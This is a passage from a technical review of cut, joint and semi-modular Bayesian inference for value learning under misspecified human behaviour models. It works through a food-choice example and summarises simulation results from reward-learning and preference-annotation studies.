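The joint estimate beats the cut for any bias up to 0.71 when τ is 0.5, but only up to 0.18 when τ is 0.1. A designer therefore needs only a rough idea of how large the bias could be, and guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. However, a wide prior removes most of the benefit of the extra data. With τ at 0.5, the shop record reduces the standard deviation of the estimate only from 0.100 to 0.098.

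The food example has the same structure as the biased-data example in Bayarri, Berger and Liu's *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (2009). *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* describes their two objections to joint inference here. Unless the prior for the bias is narrow, the large, biased sample barely reduces the uncertainty, but if the prior is narrow and wrong, the sample pulls the estimate away from the reliable data. Pompe and colleagues cite a real case of this problem in disease surveillance, where researchers had both randomised and observational data.

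Modelling the bias works well here because the bias is simple. If temptation were stronger for cake than for crisps, or rose with hunger, a single constant would not describe it, and the designer would need a richer model that could itself be wrong. With a cut, the designer does not have to describe what is wrong with the suspect record.

### Large and small misspecification

Frazier and Nott prove two results that extend this comparison to a wide class of models. The first concerns gross misspecification, where no value of θ₂ makes the suspect module match the data at the true θ₁, however much data there is. As the amount of data grows, the cut posterior concentrates around the true θ₁, while the joint posterior concentrates around a different value.

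In a model with two modules, the joint posterior minimises a Kullback-Leibler divergence that is the sum of one part from each module. The true θ₁ minimises the trusted module's part but not the sum, so the joint posterior fits the trusted data worse, and the suspect data better, than the true θ₁ would.

The result holds only if the trusted module is correct and the fault in the suspect module pulls θ₁ away from its true value. If shop choices were unbiased but noisier than the learner assumed, the suspect module would be misspecified, but the joint estimate would still approach the true value.

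With unlimited data in both records, any fixed bias is eventually above the break-even point, so this first result says little about close cases. To study those, Frazier and Nott's second result assumes that the misspecification shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations, n, grows. Real errors don't shrink in this way. The assumption is a mathematical device that keeps the bias about as large as the random error, so that neither swamps the other. For large n, the errors in the posterior means then approximately follow these distributions:

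√n · (joint estimate of θ − true θ) → Normal(I⁻¹η, I⁻¹)

√n · (cut estimate of θ₁ − true θ₁) → Normal(0, J⁻¹)

In the first line, θ stands for θ₁ and θ₂ together. The first entry in each bracket is the bias and the second is the variance. I is the information an average observation provides when the learner uses both modules, J is the information about θ₁ from the trusted module alone, and η measures how strongly the misspecification affects the parameters. The cut estimate of θ₁ has no bias. The joint estimate has a bias of unknown size, but its variance is never larger than the cut's.

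In the food example without a bias parameter, I is 1 and J is 1/11, because one choice in eleven is a considered one. The two variances are therefore 1 and 11. The joint estimate is worse when η² exceeds their difference, 10, which happens when the bias exceeds 0.105, as before.

Only the cut posterior for θ₁ has credible intervals that contain the true value as often as they should. Both posteriors for θ₂ are generally biased. Frazier and Nott state that the cut posterior has the smaller squared bias for θ₂ as well, but an example from Pompe and colleagues contradicts this.

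In that example, the trusted data measures θ₁, whose true value is 0. The suspect data follows a straight line with slope θ₂, and the model assumes that the line's intercept equals θ₁. The true line has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 1, and the inputs have a mean and variance of 1. The cut posterior holds the intercept at 0 and concentrates at a slope of 1.5. The joint posterior moves the intercept to 0.33 and concentrates at a slope of 1.33, which is closer to the true slope. The joint slope would also be closer if the true intercept were only slightly above 0.

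A cut that protects a value learner's behaviour model could therefore keep that model accurate but still lead to a worse inferred reward function than joint inference would.

### Simulated comparisons

Frazier and Nott also compared the two posteriors in a simulation with 100 trusted observations and 1,000 suspect ones. They contaminated the suspect data by drawing a share of the random errors from a distribution centred below zero. They varied this share from 0 to 90% and generated 1,000 data sets at each level.

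The joint estimate had a lower expected squared error than the cut at low contamination but a higher one at high contamination. The reported biases and variances imply a crossover between 75% and 80% contamination, where the bias of the joint estimate reaches about 0.10. This agrees with the break-even calculation, since 0.10 is also the standard error of an average of 100 trusted observations.

| Contaminated share | Bias of the joint estimate | How often the joint 95% interval contains the truth | How often the cut 95% interval does |
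|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.013 | 75% | 94% |
| 30% | −0.038 | 4% | 94% |
| 50% | −0.063 | 0% | 94% |
| 80% | −0.100 | 0% | 94% |

Over a wide range, then, the joint posterior gives a better estimate than the cut, but its interval almost never contains the truth. That might be acceptable in a system that only needs a best guess, but it is a serious fault in one that uses its uncertainty to decide how cautiously to act.

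Frazier and Nott deliberately made the bias small, because even a moderate bias favours the cut in the original example by Bayarri and colleagues. With the small bias, the joint estimate does better than the cut over a wide range, but that does not mean such cases are common.

A second simulation used the model in which one of 100 groups has an outlying average, and scored each posterior by its expected squared error, including its own spread. With five measurements per group and an outlier of 10, the joint posterior's error was more than 800 times the cut's. With 20 measurements and an outlier of 2.5, the joint posterior's error was 11% lower than the cut's. With 50 or 100 measurements and a still smaller outlier, the cut's error was slightly lower. The largest gain from joint inference was therefore far smaller than its largest loss.

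A cut can discard valuable information. *Fast Approximate Modular Inference for Option Price Prediction* (2024) considers a cut that would stop option prices from informing the other parameters of a financial model, and concludes that it would make inference more robust but lose a substantial amount of useful information.

### Checking for a conflict

These comparisons depend on the bias, which a designer doesn't know. Nott and colleagues call it an open question how bad misspecification must be before a cut is preferable. One tool they discuss, from Yu and colleagues (2023), measures how far the suspect data shifts the belief about θ₁ and checks whether a shift that large would be surprising if the whole model were correct.

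In the food example with a flat prior, this check tests whether the gap between the two averages is too large to be chance. The standard deviation of that gap is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), or 0.105, which equals the break-even bias. The observed gap of 0.50 is nearly five standard deviations, so the check would easily detect the conflict.

The check is much less useful near the threshold. At the usual 5% significance level, it would detect a bias of 0.105 only 17% of the time. At twice that bias, the joint estimate's mean squared error is almost four times the cut's, and the check would still miss the bias about half the time. A designer who uses joint inference whenever the check finds nothing will often use it when a cut would be better.

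### Choosing by predictive accuracy

Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between the cut and joint posteriors by how well they predict the data. Their main score adds up the log probabilities assigned to each observation when it is predicted from the earlier ones, and a higher score is better. Their procedure first selects the belief about θ₁ that best predicts the trusted data. Among the beliefs about both parameters that keep this belief about θ₁, it then selects the one that best predicts the suspect data.

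They tested the procedure on the biased-data example, with 100 reliable measurements of a quantity whose true value was 0 and 1,000 measurements with a bias of 1. The prior for the bias had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true bias was ten standard deviations from the prior mean.

| Belief | Score on the trusted data | Score on the suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Cut posterior | −144.5 | −1,443.4 |
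| Joint posterior | −165.0 | −1,423.2 |
| Posterior from the suspect data alone | −188.8 | −1,402.7 |

The cut predicted the trusted data best and the suspect data worst. It was the only one of the three that put most of its probability near the true values of both the quantity and the bias. Predictions of the suspect data depend only on the sum of the quantity and the bias. All three estimated this sum at about 1 but divided it differently between the two.

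The procedure selects the cut here because it scores the trusted data first. Adding the suspect data lowers the score on the trusted data by 20.5, from −144.5 to −165.0. Adding the trusted data lowers the score on the suspect data by the same amount, from −1,402.7 to −1,423.2. Bayes' theorem guarantees that the two reductions are equal, so the scores can show that the records conflict, but the analyst has to decide which one to believe.

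Another of their examples shows even more clearly that better prediction doesn't guarantee correct inference. They simulated 1,000 people, some of whom received a treatment that had no effect, and used the same kind of modules as in the job-training example. The estimated effect was close to zero under the cut posterior but wrongly negative under the joint posterior. The joint posterior still predicted the outcomes slightly better, with a score of −646.2 against −648.7.

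In cases like these, a designer who chose between joint inference and a cut by how accurately each predicts everyday behaviour would make the wrong choice. Most of a value learner's data is everyday behaviour, so an overall accuracy score would tend to favour whichever method fits that behaviour best.

Under misspecification, a learner can even score better on prediction before it sees any data than after. In a simple case from Jacob and colleagues, the real data has mean 0 and variance 2, but the model assumes a variance of 1 around an unknown mean. Before the learner sees any data, its uncertainty about the mean adds another 1 to the variance, so its predictions are exactly right. With unlimited data, it finds the right mean but predicts a variance of 1, which is too small.

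Jacob and colleagues also warn that a shared parameter may not mean the same thing in both modules. In the food example, θ is whatever the considered choices measure in the trusted module, and whatever the shop choices measure in the suspect module. Using one symbol for both assumes they are the same quantity.

### When the trusted part is wrong

Pompe and colleagues show that, as data accumulates, the cut posterior concentrates on the value of θ₁ that best fits the trusted module. If that module is misspecified, this value can be wrong, and the cut stops any other data from correcting it.

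Suppose the person in the food example makes idealised plans, and their true preference is −0.05, slightly towards cake. The considered choices, which average 0.20, overstate the preference for healthy food by 0.25, and the shop choices understate it by 0.25. The cut estimate is therefore off by 0.25 and has the wrong sign. The joint estimate of −0.25 is off by 0.20 and has the right sign, because the two errors partly cancel. If the shop choices were exactly right, the cut estimate would be off by 0.50 and the joint estimate by only 0.05.

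A bad prior can reduce coverage even when the trusted likelihood is correct. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* reports a simulation of the biased-data example with 20 reliable observations and 1,000 biased ones, where the true value and the bias were both 5. With a vague prior for the true value, the cut posterior's 95% intervals contained that value in 94% of 1,000 data sets, compared with 81% for the joint posterior. With a prior that had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, coverage fell to 81% for the cut posterior and 43% for the joint posterior.

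The mistaken prior counts as one extra observation of 10 and pulls the average of the 20 reliable observations from 5 to about 5.24. That shift is roughly one standard error, enough to make many of the intervals miss the true value. The cut still did better than joint inference, which also relied on a poor prior for the bias. The paper reduces the damage by changing how strongly the method penalises beliefs that differ from the prior. The most robust version lowered the typical error from 0.32 to 0.24, but its intervals contained the true value in every data set, so they were probably wider than necessary.

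The prior matters most when a cut prevents the learner from updating a parameter at all. *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior* (2024) warns that if the analyst understands the parameter poorly, such a cut may give results that are too vague to be useful or "completely unreliable". The cut was a poor choice in the paper's simulation, where the analyst assumed that the parameter had a standard deviation of 0.5 while the true figure ranged from 0.1 to 6.

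A value learner would run the same risk if its designer fixed the rationality coefficient at a conventional value, because no amount of data could then correct the scale of the inferred preferences.

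## Experiments that fit the behaviour model separately or jointly

Several reward-learning researchers have learned a behaviour model from tasks with known rewards, frozen it, and used it to infer unknown rewards. Others have estimated the behaviour model and the rewards together. Reward-learning researchers have not yet tested a formal cut, so these experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether fitting the two separately helps a value learner.

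Early versions of the separate approach measured only one part of the behaviour model. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes work from 2017 in which Milliken and Hollinger estimated drivers' expertise using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine used tasks with known rewards to learn how people believed their actions would affect the environment. They then used those beliefs to infer people's goals in new tasks.

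### A planner learned from known rewards

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole behaviour model, including people's biases. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Because the people were simulated, the researchers knew the true rewards and could choose the biases.

One simulated person planned optimally. Two discounted the future hyperbolically: the naive one gave in to small rewards along the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a detour. A myopic person looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

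The behaviour model is a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm. It takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts the person's actions. If the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until its predictions match the person's behaviour. If the network is frozen, the same procedure adjusts the rewards instead. Joint training adjusts both at once.

Every version that learned the person's biases had 8,000 demonstrations, each recording what the person would do from every square of one grid. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

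| Method | How the learner obtained its behaviour model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner learned first, then frozen | From 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Joint training from a near-optimal start | From 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards, after practice on 7,000 simulated optimal ones | 86.4% |
| Joint training without that start | From 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards | 2.6% |
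| Noisy rationality | By assumption | 79.7% |
| Optimality | By assumption | 67.0% |

Joint training failed without the near-optimal start, as Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result would suggest. The data do not determine how to divide the explanation of behaviour between the planner and the rewards. The score was 2.6% for all twelve people, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with what each person wanted.

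Yet this method predicted behaviour best. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for joint training with the near-optimal start and 62.0% for the frozen planner. A designer choosing by predictive accuracy would have picked the method that learned almost nothing about values.

The frozen planner's lead of about three points over the better joint method came entirely from two of the twelve people, the noisy hyperbolic discounters. It scored 98.5% and 98.8% with them, against 75.8% and 77.0% for joint training. Averaged over the other ten, joint training was ahead by 0.7 points. Most of those ten were close to optimal, so joint training's near-optimal start was a good assumption about them. The frozen planner had no such start, so it had to learn even ordinary planning from the demonstrations.

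### A clean test of cutting

The three-point gap does not measure the benefit of a cut, because the two versions had different training data. The frozen version learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The joint version had no such tasks, but it had 7,000 simulated optimal demonstrations that the frozen version lacked. Either difference could account for the gap.

A clean test would give the separate and joint versions the same tasks with known rewards, the same tasks with unknown rewards, and the same starting network. The separate version would train the network on the known-reward tasks alone and then freeze it. The joint version would train it on all the tasks while inferring the unknown rewards. The two would then differ only in whether the unknown-reward tasks could change the behaviour model, which is the feedback that a cut removes.

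The balance of data would also have to be realistic. With 7,000 calibration tasks and 1,000 others, feedback would probably change the network very little, whether it helped or hurt. A value learner is more likely to have a hundred calibration tasks and many thousands of everyday choices.

The experimenter would then introduce a fault and increase it in steps, for example by leaving something the person cares about out of the learner's reward function. Joint training should do better while the fault is small, and the cut should do better beyond some threshold, as in the food example. In a second set of runs, the person's biases could differ between the calibration tasks and the rest. This would test the cut's main weakness, which is that a frozen planner cannot adapt. None of the experiments in this section made either comparison.

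### The cost of a flexible planner

Shah and colleagues also measured how much the neural network's approximate planning lowered its score. They replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed the person was optimal. When the person was optimal, the exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the frozen network and 88.5% for joint training. It also scored higher than both networks for each of the five biased people who chose without noise, although it accounted for none of their biases.

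Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. That fairly describes the results for the six people without noise. But the exact planner scored under 9% with two of the noisy people, and its average over all twelve people was only 71.9%. Exact planning with a suitable allowance for noise might have beaten every other method, but the experiment did not include it.

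The scoring also penalised wrong behaviour models only lightly. A learner that finds the best square can go there and stay, so it earns nearly the maximum even if it misjudges every other reward. An unmodelled bias might have lowered the score more in a task that required trade-offs between several rewards.

### Calibrating the rationality coefficient

A much simpler form of calibration estimates only β. Researchers have often set β to 1 or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, instead estimated it from a short calibration phase. They chose four reward functions, asked for feedback five times on each, and found the β that best fitted that feedback. They then held β fixed while inferring an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. They repeated this for demonstrations,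 comparisons and emergency stops.

This is close to a cut that protects the behaviour model, because the final answers cannot change the estimate of β. But it carries forward only a single best estimate, whereas a cut posterior would also carry forward the uncertainty about β. With only twenty answers, that uncertainty can be large. If each answer compared two options one point apart and the true β were 1, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.5.

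In simulations with noisily rational people, the fitted β led to much better decisions than the default of 1 when people were very noisy, and did about as well as the true β. When people were more reliable than the default assumed, the default did little harm. To see why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, it helps to rewrite the noisy-rationality formula for the chosen option c:

P(c | r) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β · (r(c′) − r(c))))

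where the sum runs over the options c′ that the person did not choose. At β = 0, every reward function gives the choice the same probability, so the learner keeps its prior. As β rises, any reward function that makes some other option better has a term in the sum that grows exponentially, and its probability for the choice falls towards zero. A reward function that makes the chosen option the best has only shrinking terms, and its probability rises towards one. A higher β therefore makes the learner more confident in whatever the choice seems to show.

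This is harmful when the choice was a mistake. Suppose the best option beat the chosen one by a margin m under the true reward function. The sum then includes exp(β · m), so the probability of the choice under that function is less than exp(−β · m). The penalty on the true reward function therefore grows exponentially with the assumed β.

Suppose a person compares pairs of options and never makes a mistake. Whatever β the learner assumes, the true reward function gives each choice a probability of at least one half, and a reward function that ranks the pair the other way gives it at most one half. A low β therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. Ghosal and colleagues state a stronger result, that the true reward function is a best fit at any β. Their proof omits the formula's denominator, and the result does not hold in general, because a reward function that exaggerates the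 preference can fit the same choice better.

For example, suppose a person values tea 1 unit more than coffee and the learner sees five choices. If the person's β is 1, they choose coffee at least three times with a probability of about 12%. After three coffees and two teas, a learner that assumes a β of 10 gives odds of 22,000 to 1 that the person prefers coffee by 1 unit rather than tea by 1 unit. With the correct β, the odds would be only 2.7 to 1. If instead the person's β is 10 and the learner assumes 0.1, the person almost certainly picks tea all five times. The learner is then only 62% sure that they prefer tea, but it still serves the right drink.

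### Calibration with biased and real people

In those simulations, noisy rationality was the correct model once β was right. Ghosal and colleagues also tested a misspecified model by simulating people with biases that no value of β could reproduce. Fitting β improved on the default for people who were short-sighted or who judged an experience by its most intense moment, but made no difference for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where fitting β helped, the learner often did much worse than one with an exact model of the bias.

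When people were extremely short-sighted, the noisy-rationality model matched their behaviour closely once β was fitted, but the learner still did worse than one with the exact model, because many different reward functions matched the behaviour about equally well. Calibrating β corrects how much weight the learner gives the evidence, but it cannot separate reward functions that the behaviour model fails to distinguish.

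Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers added slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. They fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

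The behaviour model was presumably misspecified here, since real people are not exactly noisily rational, but nobody knows by how much. The calibration and test tasks were also nearly the same, so the study supports calibrating on similar tasks but cannot show how well a β learned in a game would carry over to someone's everyday choices.

The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. A demonstration is a choice among many possible actions, so it reveals a lot when the person chooses reliably. A very noisy person will often pick an action that reveals almost nothing, so a well-chosen comparison is more informative because it offers only two useful options. A learner with the wrong β may therefore request the wrong kind of feedback and also misread it.

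In one simulation, people's demonstrations were very noisy (β = 0.1) and their comparisons were reliable (β = 10). Using the correct β values to choose the questions was especially important in that case. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable type of feedback, and the default overestimated β for every type. Using the correct β values to interpret the answers had a significant effect in that case.

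*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of each question. A value of zero means the person ignored the feature when answering. The robot sets these values before it asks and does not revise them based on the answers, so they are assumptions about the person's attention.

### Information in people's mistakes

Freezing a rough behaviour model can waste information, because biased behaviour can reveal more about values than rational behaviour does. Someone who always picks the better drink will choose tea over coffee whether they prefer it by 1 or by 3. A noisily rational person with a β of 1 will choose tea 73% of the time if they prefer it by 1 and 95% if they prefer it by 3, so how often they choose coffee shows how strong the preference is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proved that in some problems, rational behaviour carries no information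 about the reward function while noisy behaviour identifies it completely.

A similar effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged normally. Watching the first driver removed less than 1% of the learner's initial uncertainty, while watching the second removed about half.

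These results show joint inference under the most favourable conditions, because the learner knew exactly which bias the driver had. Chan and colleagues also misspecified the behaviour model on purpose, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. The learner assumed noisy rationality with a β of 10, while the simulated people had other biases. The learner sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

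A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting. Calibration tasks might therefore be worthwhile even if they only identify the kind of bias a person has. Chan and colleagues did not compare separate and joint estimation, since their learner never had to estimate the bias.

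### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Joint estimation in reward learning began partly as a way to cope with scarce data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) considered a learner that doesn't know how actions change the environment and cannot collect more data. Demonstrations contain some of this information, because an expert's choices reflect the outcomes the expert expects. In a synthetic environment and a transfer task, joint estimation needed less data and gave more accurate estimates of both the rewards and the environment. The method made up for missing knowledge of the environment rather than correcting a wrong account of how the expert chooses.

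Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, applied joint estimation to people's mistaken beliefs. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. A learner that assumes the owner understands the robot will misinterpret the rating.

In one simulation, a person rated a robot's movements around a small grid while believing that its up and down controls were reversed. One method jointly estimated the rewards and the believed controls, and recovered both. Two methods that assumed the person knew the real controls inferred the opposite preferences. The simulation generated the ratings from the true rewards and the mistaken beliefs, as the joint method assumed, so that method's behaviour model was essentially correct and the other two methods'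 models were misspecified.

Gong and Zhang also asked people online to rate a coffee-delivery robot that could use an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, and each group provided 12 valid responses. In a questionnaire, people who saw the humanoid cared more about keeping the robot dry. They also thought it more likely to spill the coffee, although the researchers had made it less likely to. The joint method recovered both differences from the ratings alone, while a version that assumed people's beliefs were correct got the difference in preference backwards.

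This is encouraging evidence from real people, with a behaviour model that was probably imperfect. However, the experiment compares joint estimation with making a false assumption about beliefs, not with learning beliefs separately. Participants answered direct questions about the risk of spilling in the questionnaire. Those answers could have formed a trusted module, but Gong and Zhang used them only to check the result.

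They also argue that the impossibility result does not apply to their method, because the result covers learners that don't know how people turn rewards into actions, while their method assumes a particular process and estimates only its inputs. This rules out a planner that ignores rewards, but only by assumption. They acknowledge that different combinations of rewards and beliefs can still explain the same ratings, and that estimating beliefs makes this ambiguity worse.

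### Annotators who differ in reliability

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they collect comparisons from people with different levels of expertise and care. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate the reward function jointly with a rationality coefficient that depends on information about the annotator. The coefficient can be negative for annotators who tend to prefer the worse answer.

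Comparisons reveal only the product of rationality and reward, so Liu and colleagues fix part of the rationality formula in advance and estimate the rest. The fixed part sets the scale by assumption, whereas the separate approach would measure it with calibration tasks.

Their algorithm alternates between small improvements to the reward estimates and to the rationality estimates. They proved that it converges to the true values if it starts close enough to them and the two sets of parameters interact only weakly. The reward estimates are less precise than they would be if rationality were known, because a change in reward can partly have the same effect as a change in rationality, and vice versa.

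In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values about 95% of the time. The simulated annotators followed the assumed behaviour model exactly, so this result shows that joint estimation can give well-calibrated intervals when that model is correct. The simulations did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

Horter and colleagues (2026) take their estimate of reliability from outside the preference data. A language model judge estimates how likely each human comparison is to reflect a cognitive bias, and comparisons that look biased get a lower β. As in a cut, fitting the reward model cannot change these values.

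The test used the simulated comparisons described earlier, in which the biased answer usually wins. A language model trained with the judge's values gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. With a fixed β of 1, it did so 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training.

The difference arises because, when the two answers have equal scores, each comparison raises the winner's score in proportion to the comparison's β. If there are three biased comparisons for every correct one, the correct answer gets the higher score only if its comparisons have more than three times the β of the biased ones. With a fixed β, the biased answer always gets the higher score, and the language model then learns to give it almost every time.

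The behaviour model was clearly misspecified here, since no β can make a worse answer win most of the time. Joint estimation would probably not have solved the problem. If the learner fitted a β for each comparison along with the rewards, the best fit would match the biased majority and treat the correct comparisons as noise.

The method's success depends on how well the judge recognises bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by one point at most. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they were consistently backwards. In these data sets, the unbiased answer is also the correct one, so a good judge comes close to identifying the correct answers. Judging whether a person's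 choice of career or dinner reflects a bias would be much harder.

### One faulty source among several

*MAVRL* reports the most direct recent test of joint inference with a faulty source. It combined simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, and made one type much less reliable than the learner assumed while leaving the others sound. For example, the learner assumed a β of 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1, and a β of 5 for comparisons when the true value was 0.01.

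The test used three small gridworlds. A score of 100 means the inferred rewards led to behaviour about as good as the true rewards would have produced, and 0 means the behaviour was no better than random.

| Feedback used | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types, all sound | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| All four, faulty comparisons | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| All four, faulty ratings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
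| All four, faulty stops | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| All four, faulty demonstrations | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| Sound comparisons and ratings only | 92 | 82 | 90 |

Joint inference worked well under three of the four faults. When the comparisons were faulty, its score stayed at 90 or above, whereas a learner that used only the faulty comparisons scored between 20 and 47. A cut would have had little room to improve on joint inference for these faults.

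Faulty demonstrations were much more damaging, even though the learner had only one demonstration in each gridworld, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. This is probably because a demonstration contains many actions. With an assumed β of 10, the learner treats nearly every action as a deliberate choice, so random moves become strong evidence for the wrong rewards. *MAVRL* sets the influence of each source by its assumed likelihood, so a source wrongly assumed to be precise gets too much weight.

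The last row of the table shows how well a learner could have done by ignoring the demonstrations. Learning from comparisons and ratings alone scored 17 to 54 points higher than learning from all four types when the demonstrations were faulty. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that isolating a faulty source can beat joint inference.

The comparison is limited because each score averages only ten runs, and the scores with faulty demonstrations have standard errors of 9 to 17 points. The simulated people were also noisier than the learner assumed, but not biased in a consistent direction, so the test provides little evidence about faults like temptation. A designer would also have had to know which source to distrust, because when the demonstrations were sound, using all four types beat using comparisons and ratings alone in all three gridworlds.

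## Partial cuts and how to set their strength

In the gridworld tests, ignoring the demonstrations helped when they were faulty and hurt when they were sound. A designer who is unsure about a source can also give it partial influence. *Semi-Modular Inference* (Carmona and Nicholls, 2020) introduced semi-modular posteriors, a family of beliefs between the cut posterior and the joint posterior. An influence parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much the suspect data can affect the shared parameter θ₁.

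### Weakening the suspect likelihood

Carmona and Nicholls raise the suspect module's likelihood to a power λ, which is the influence parameter. The learner first forms a belief about θ₁:

p_λ(θ₁, θ₂′ | X, Y) ∝ p(X | θ₁) · p(Y | θ₁, θ₂′)^λ · p(θ₁, θ₂′)

Here θ₂′ is a temporary copy of θ₂, the suspect module's own parameter. The learner averages over this copy and discards it. It then learns θ₂ itself from the suspect data at full strength, for each plausible value of θ₁:

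p_λ(θ₁, θ₂ | X, Y) = p_λ(θ₁ | X, Y) · p(θ₂ | θ₁, Y)

At λ = 0, the suspect likelihood is 1 for every parameter value, so the belief about θ₁ depends only on the trusted data and the result is the cut posterior. At λ = 1, the first formula is Bayes' theorem and the result is the joint posterior. For values between 0 and 1, the learner in effect counts each suspect observation λ times when it learns θ₁. The second step is needed because the first understates what the suspect data show about θ₂. A designer who only wants to know θ₁ can skip the second step.

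In the simple version of the food example, the 100 considered choices average 0.20 and the 1,000 shop choices average −0.30. With λ = 0.01, the shop record counts as ten choices, so the estimate is (20 − 3)/110, or 0.155, with a standard deviation of 0.095. This gives a 95% probability that the person prefers the healthy option. With λ = 0.1, the shop record counts as much as the considered choices, and the estimate falls to −0.05. Because the suspect shop record is so large, even a small λ can give it too much influence.

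### Averaging the two posteriors

Frazier and Nott use a weighted average instead:

p_ω(θ₁ | X, Y) = (1 − ω) · p(θ₁ | X) + ω · p(θ₁ | X, Y)

The belief about θ₂ given θ₁ stays the same. Setting ω to 0 gives the cut posterior and setting it to 1 gives the joint posterior.

The two forms can have the same mean but represent different beliefs. In the food example, ω = 0.1 gives a mean of 0.155, the same as λ = 0.01. But the power gives a single bell curve around 0.155, while the average puts 90% of its probability around 0.20 and 10% around −0.25. The average's standard deviation is 0.17, larger than that of either posterior it combines, and it gives only an 88% chance that the healthy option is preferred. The power suits a designer who thinks the shop record is weak evidence, while the average suits one who thinks it is either sound or worthless but doesn't know which.

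The same λ can also have different effects in different versions of the method. *Semi-Modular Inference* applies the power before averaging over θ₂. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* lists a variant that applies it afterwards, to the whole feedback term. Suppose the food model includes an effect of the shop whose prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the full shop record counts as 91 considered choices. With λ = 0.1, the record counts as 50 choices if we apply the power before averaging and as 9 if we apply it afterwards.

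Like the cut posterior, the power form generally requires nested sampling. Carmona and Nicholls estimate that it typically takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary joint sampling. Frazier and Nott developed a version based on large-sample approximations that needs less computation and gave similar results.

### How much a partial cut can gain

If a designer knew the bias b in the shop choices, the best power would follow from a short calculation. The most accurate weighted average of two independent sources weights each one by the inverse of its mean squared error. The average of n₂ shop choices has a mean squared error of b² + 1/n₂, the same as the average of n₂/(1 + n₂b²) unbiased choices. The best power is therefore

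λ = 1/(1 + n₂b²)

| Bias in the shop | Best λ | Error of the cut | Error of the joint estimate | Error at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 0.105 | 0.08 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0340 | 0.0080 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.2075 | 0.0096 |

The errors are mean squared errors for 100 considered choices and 1,000 shop choices. A partial cut helps most at the break-even bias of 0.105, where the cut and joint estimates have the same error and the best mixture nearly halves it. With a bias of 0.5, a partial cut improves on the full cut by only 4%.

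Carmona and Nicholls tested the method on the biased-data example, with 25 noisy but unbiased measurements and 50 more precise ones with a bias of 1. The prior for the bias was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same kind of calculation gives expected errors of 0.160 for the cut, 0.204 for the joint posterior and 0.138 for the best partial cut (λ of about 0.03). The λ with the best predictive score lay strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of 1,000 simulated data sets. With that λ, the estimate of the shared quantity was closer to the truth than the cut estimate in 46% of the data sets and identical to the cut estimate in almost all the others.

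### Choosing the strength by prediction

Carmona and Nicholls choose the λ that best predicts new data, measured by the expected log probability of a new observation. They estimate this score for each λ in a grid and keep the one with the highest score. To estimate it, they either leave out one observation at a time and predict it from the rest, or use a formula that approximates the same result. If the model is correct and the data are informative, the best λ should be close to 1.

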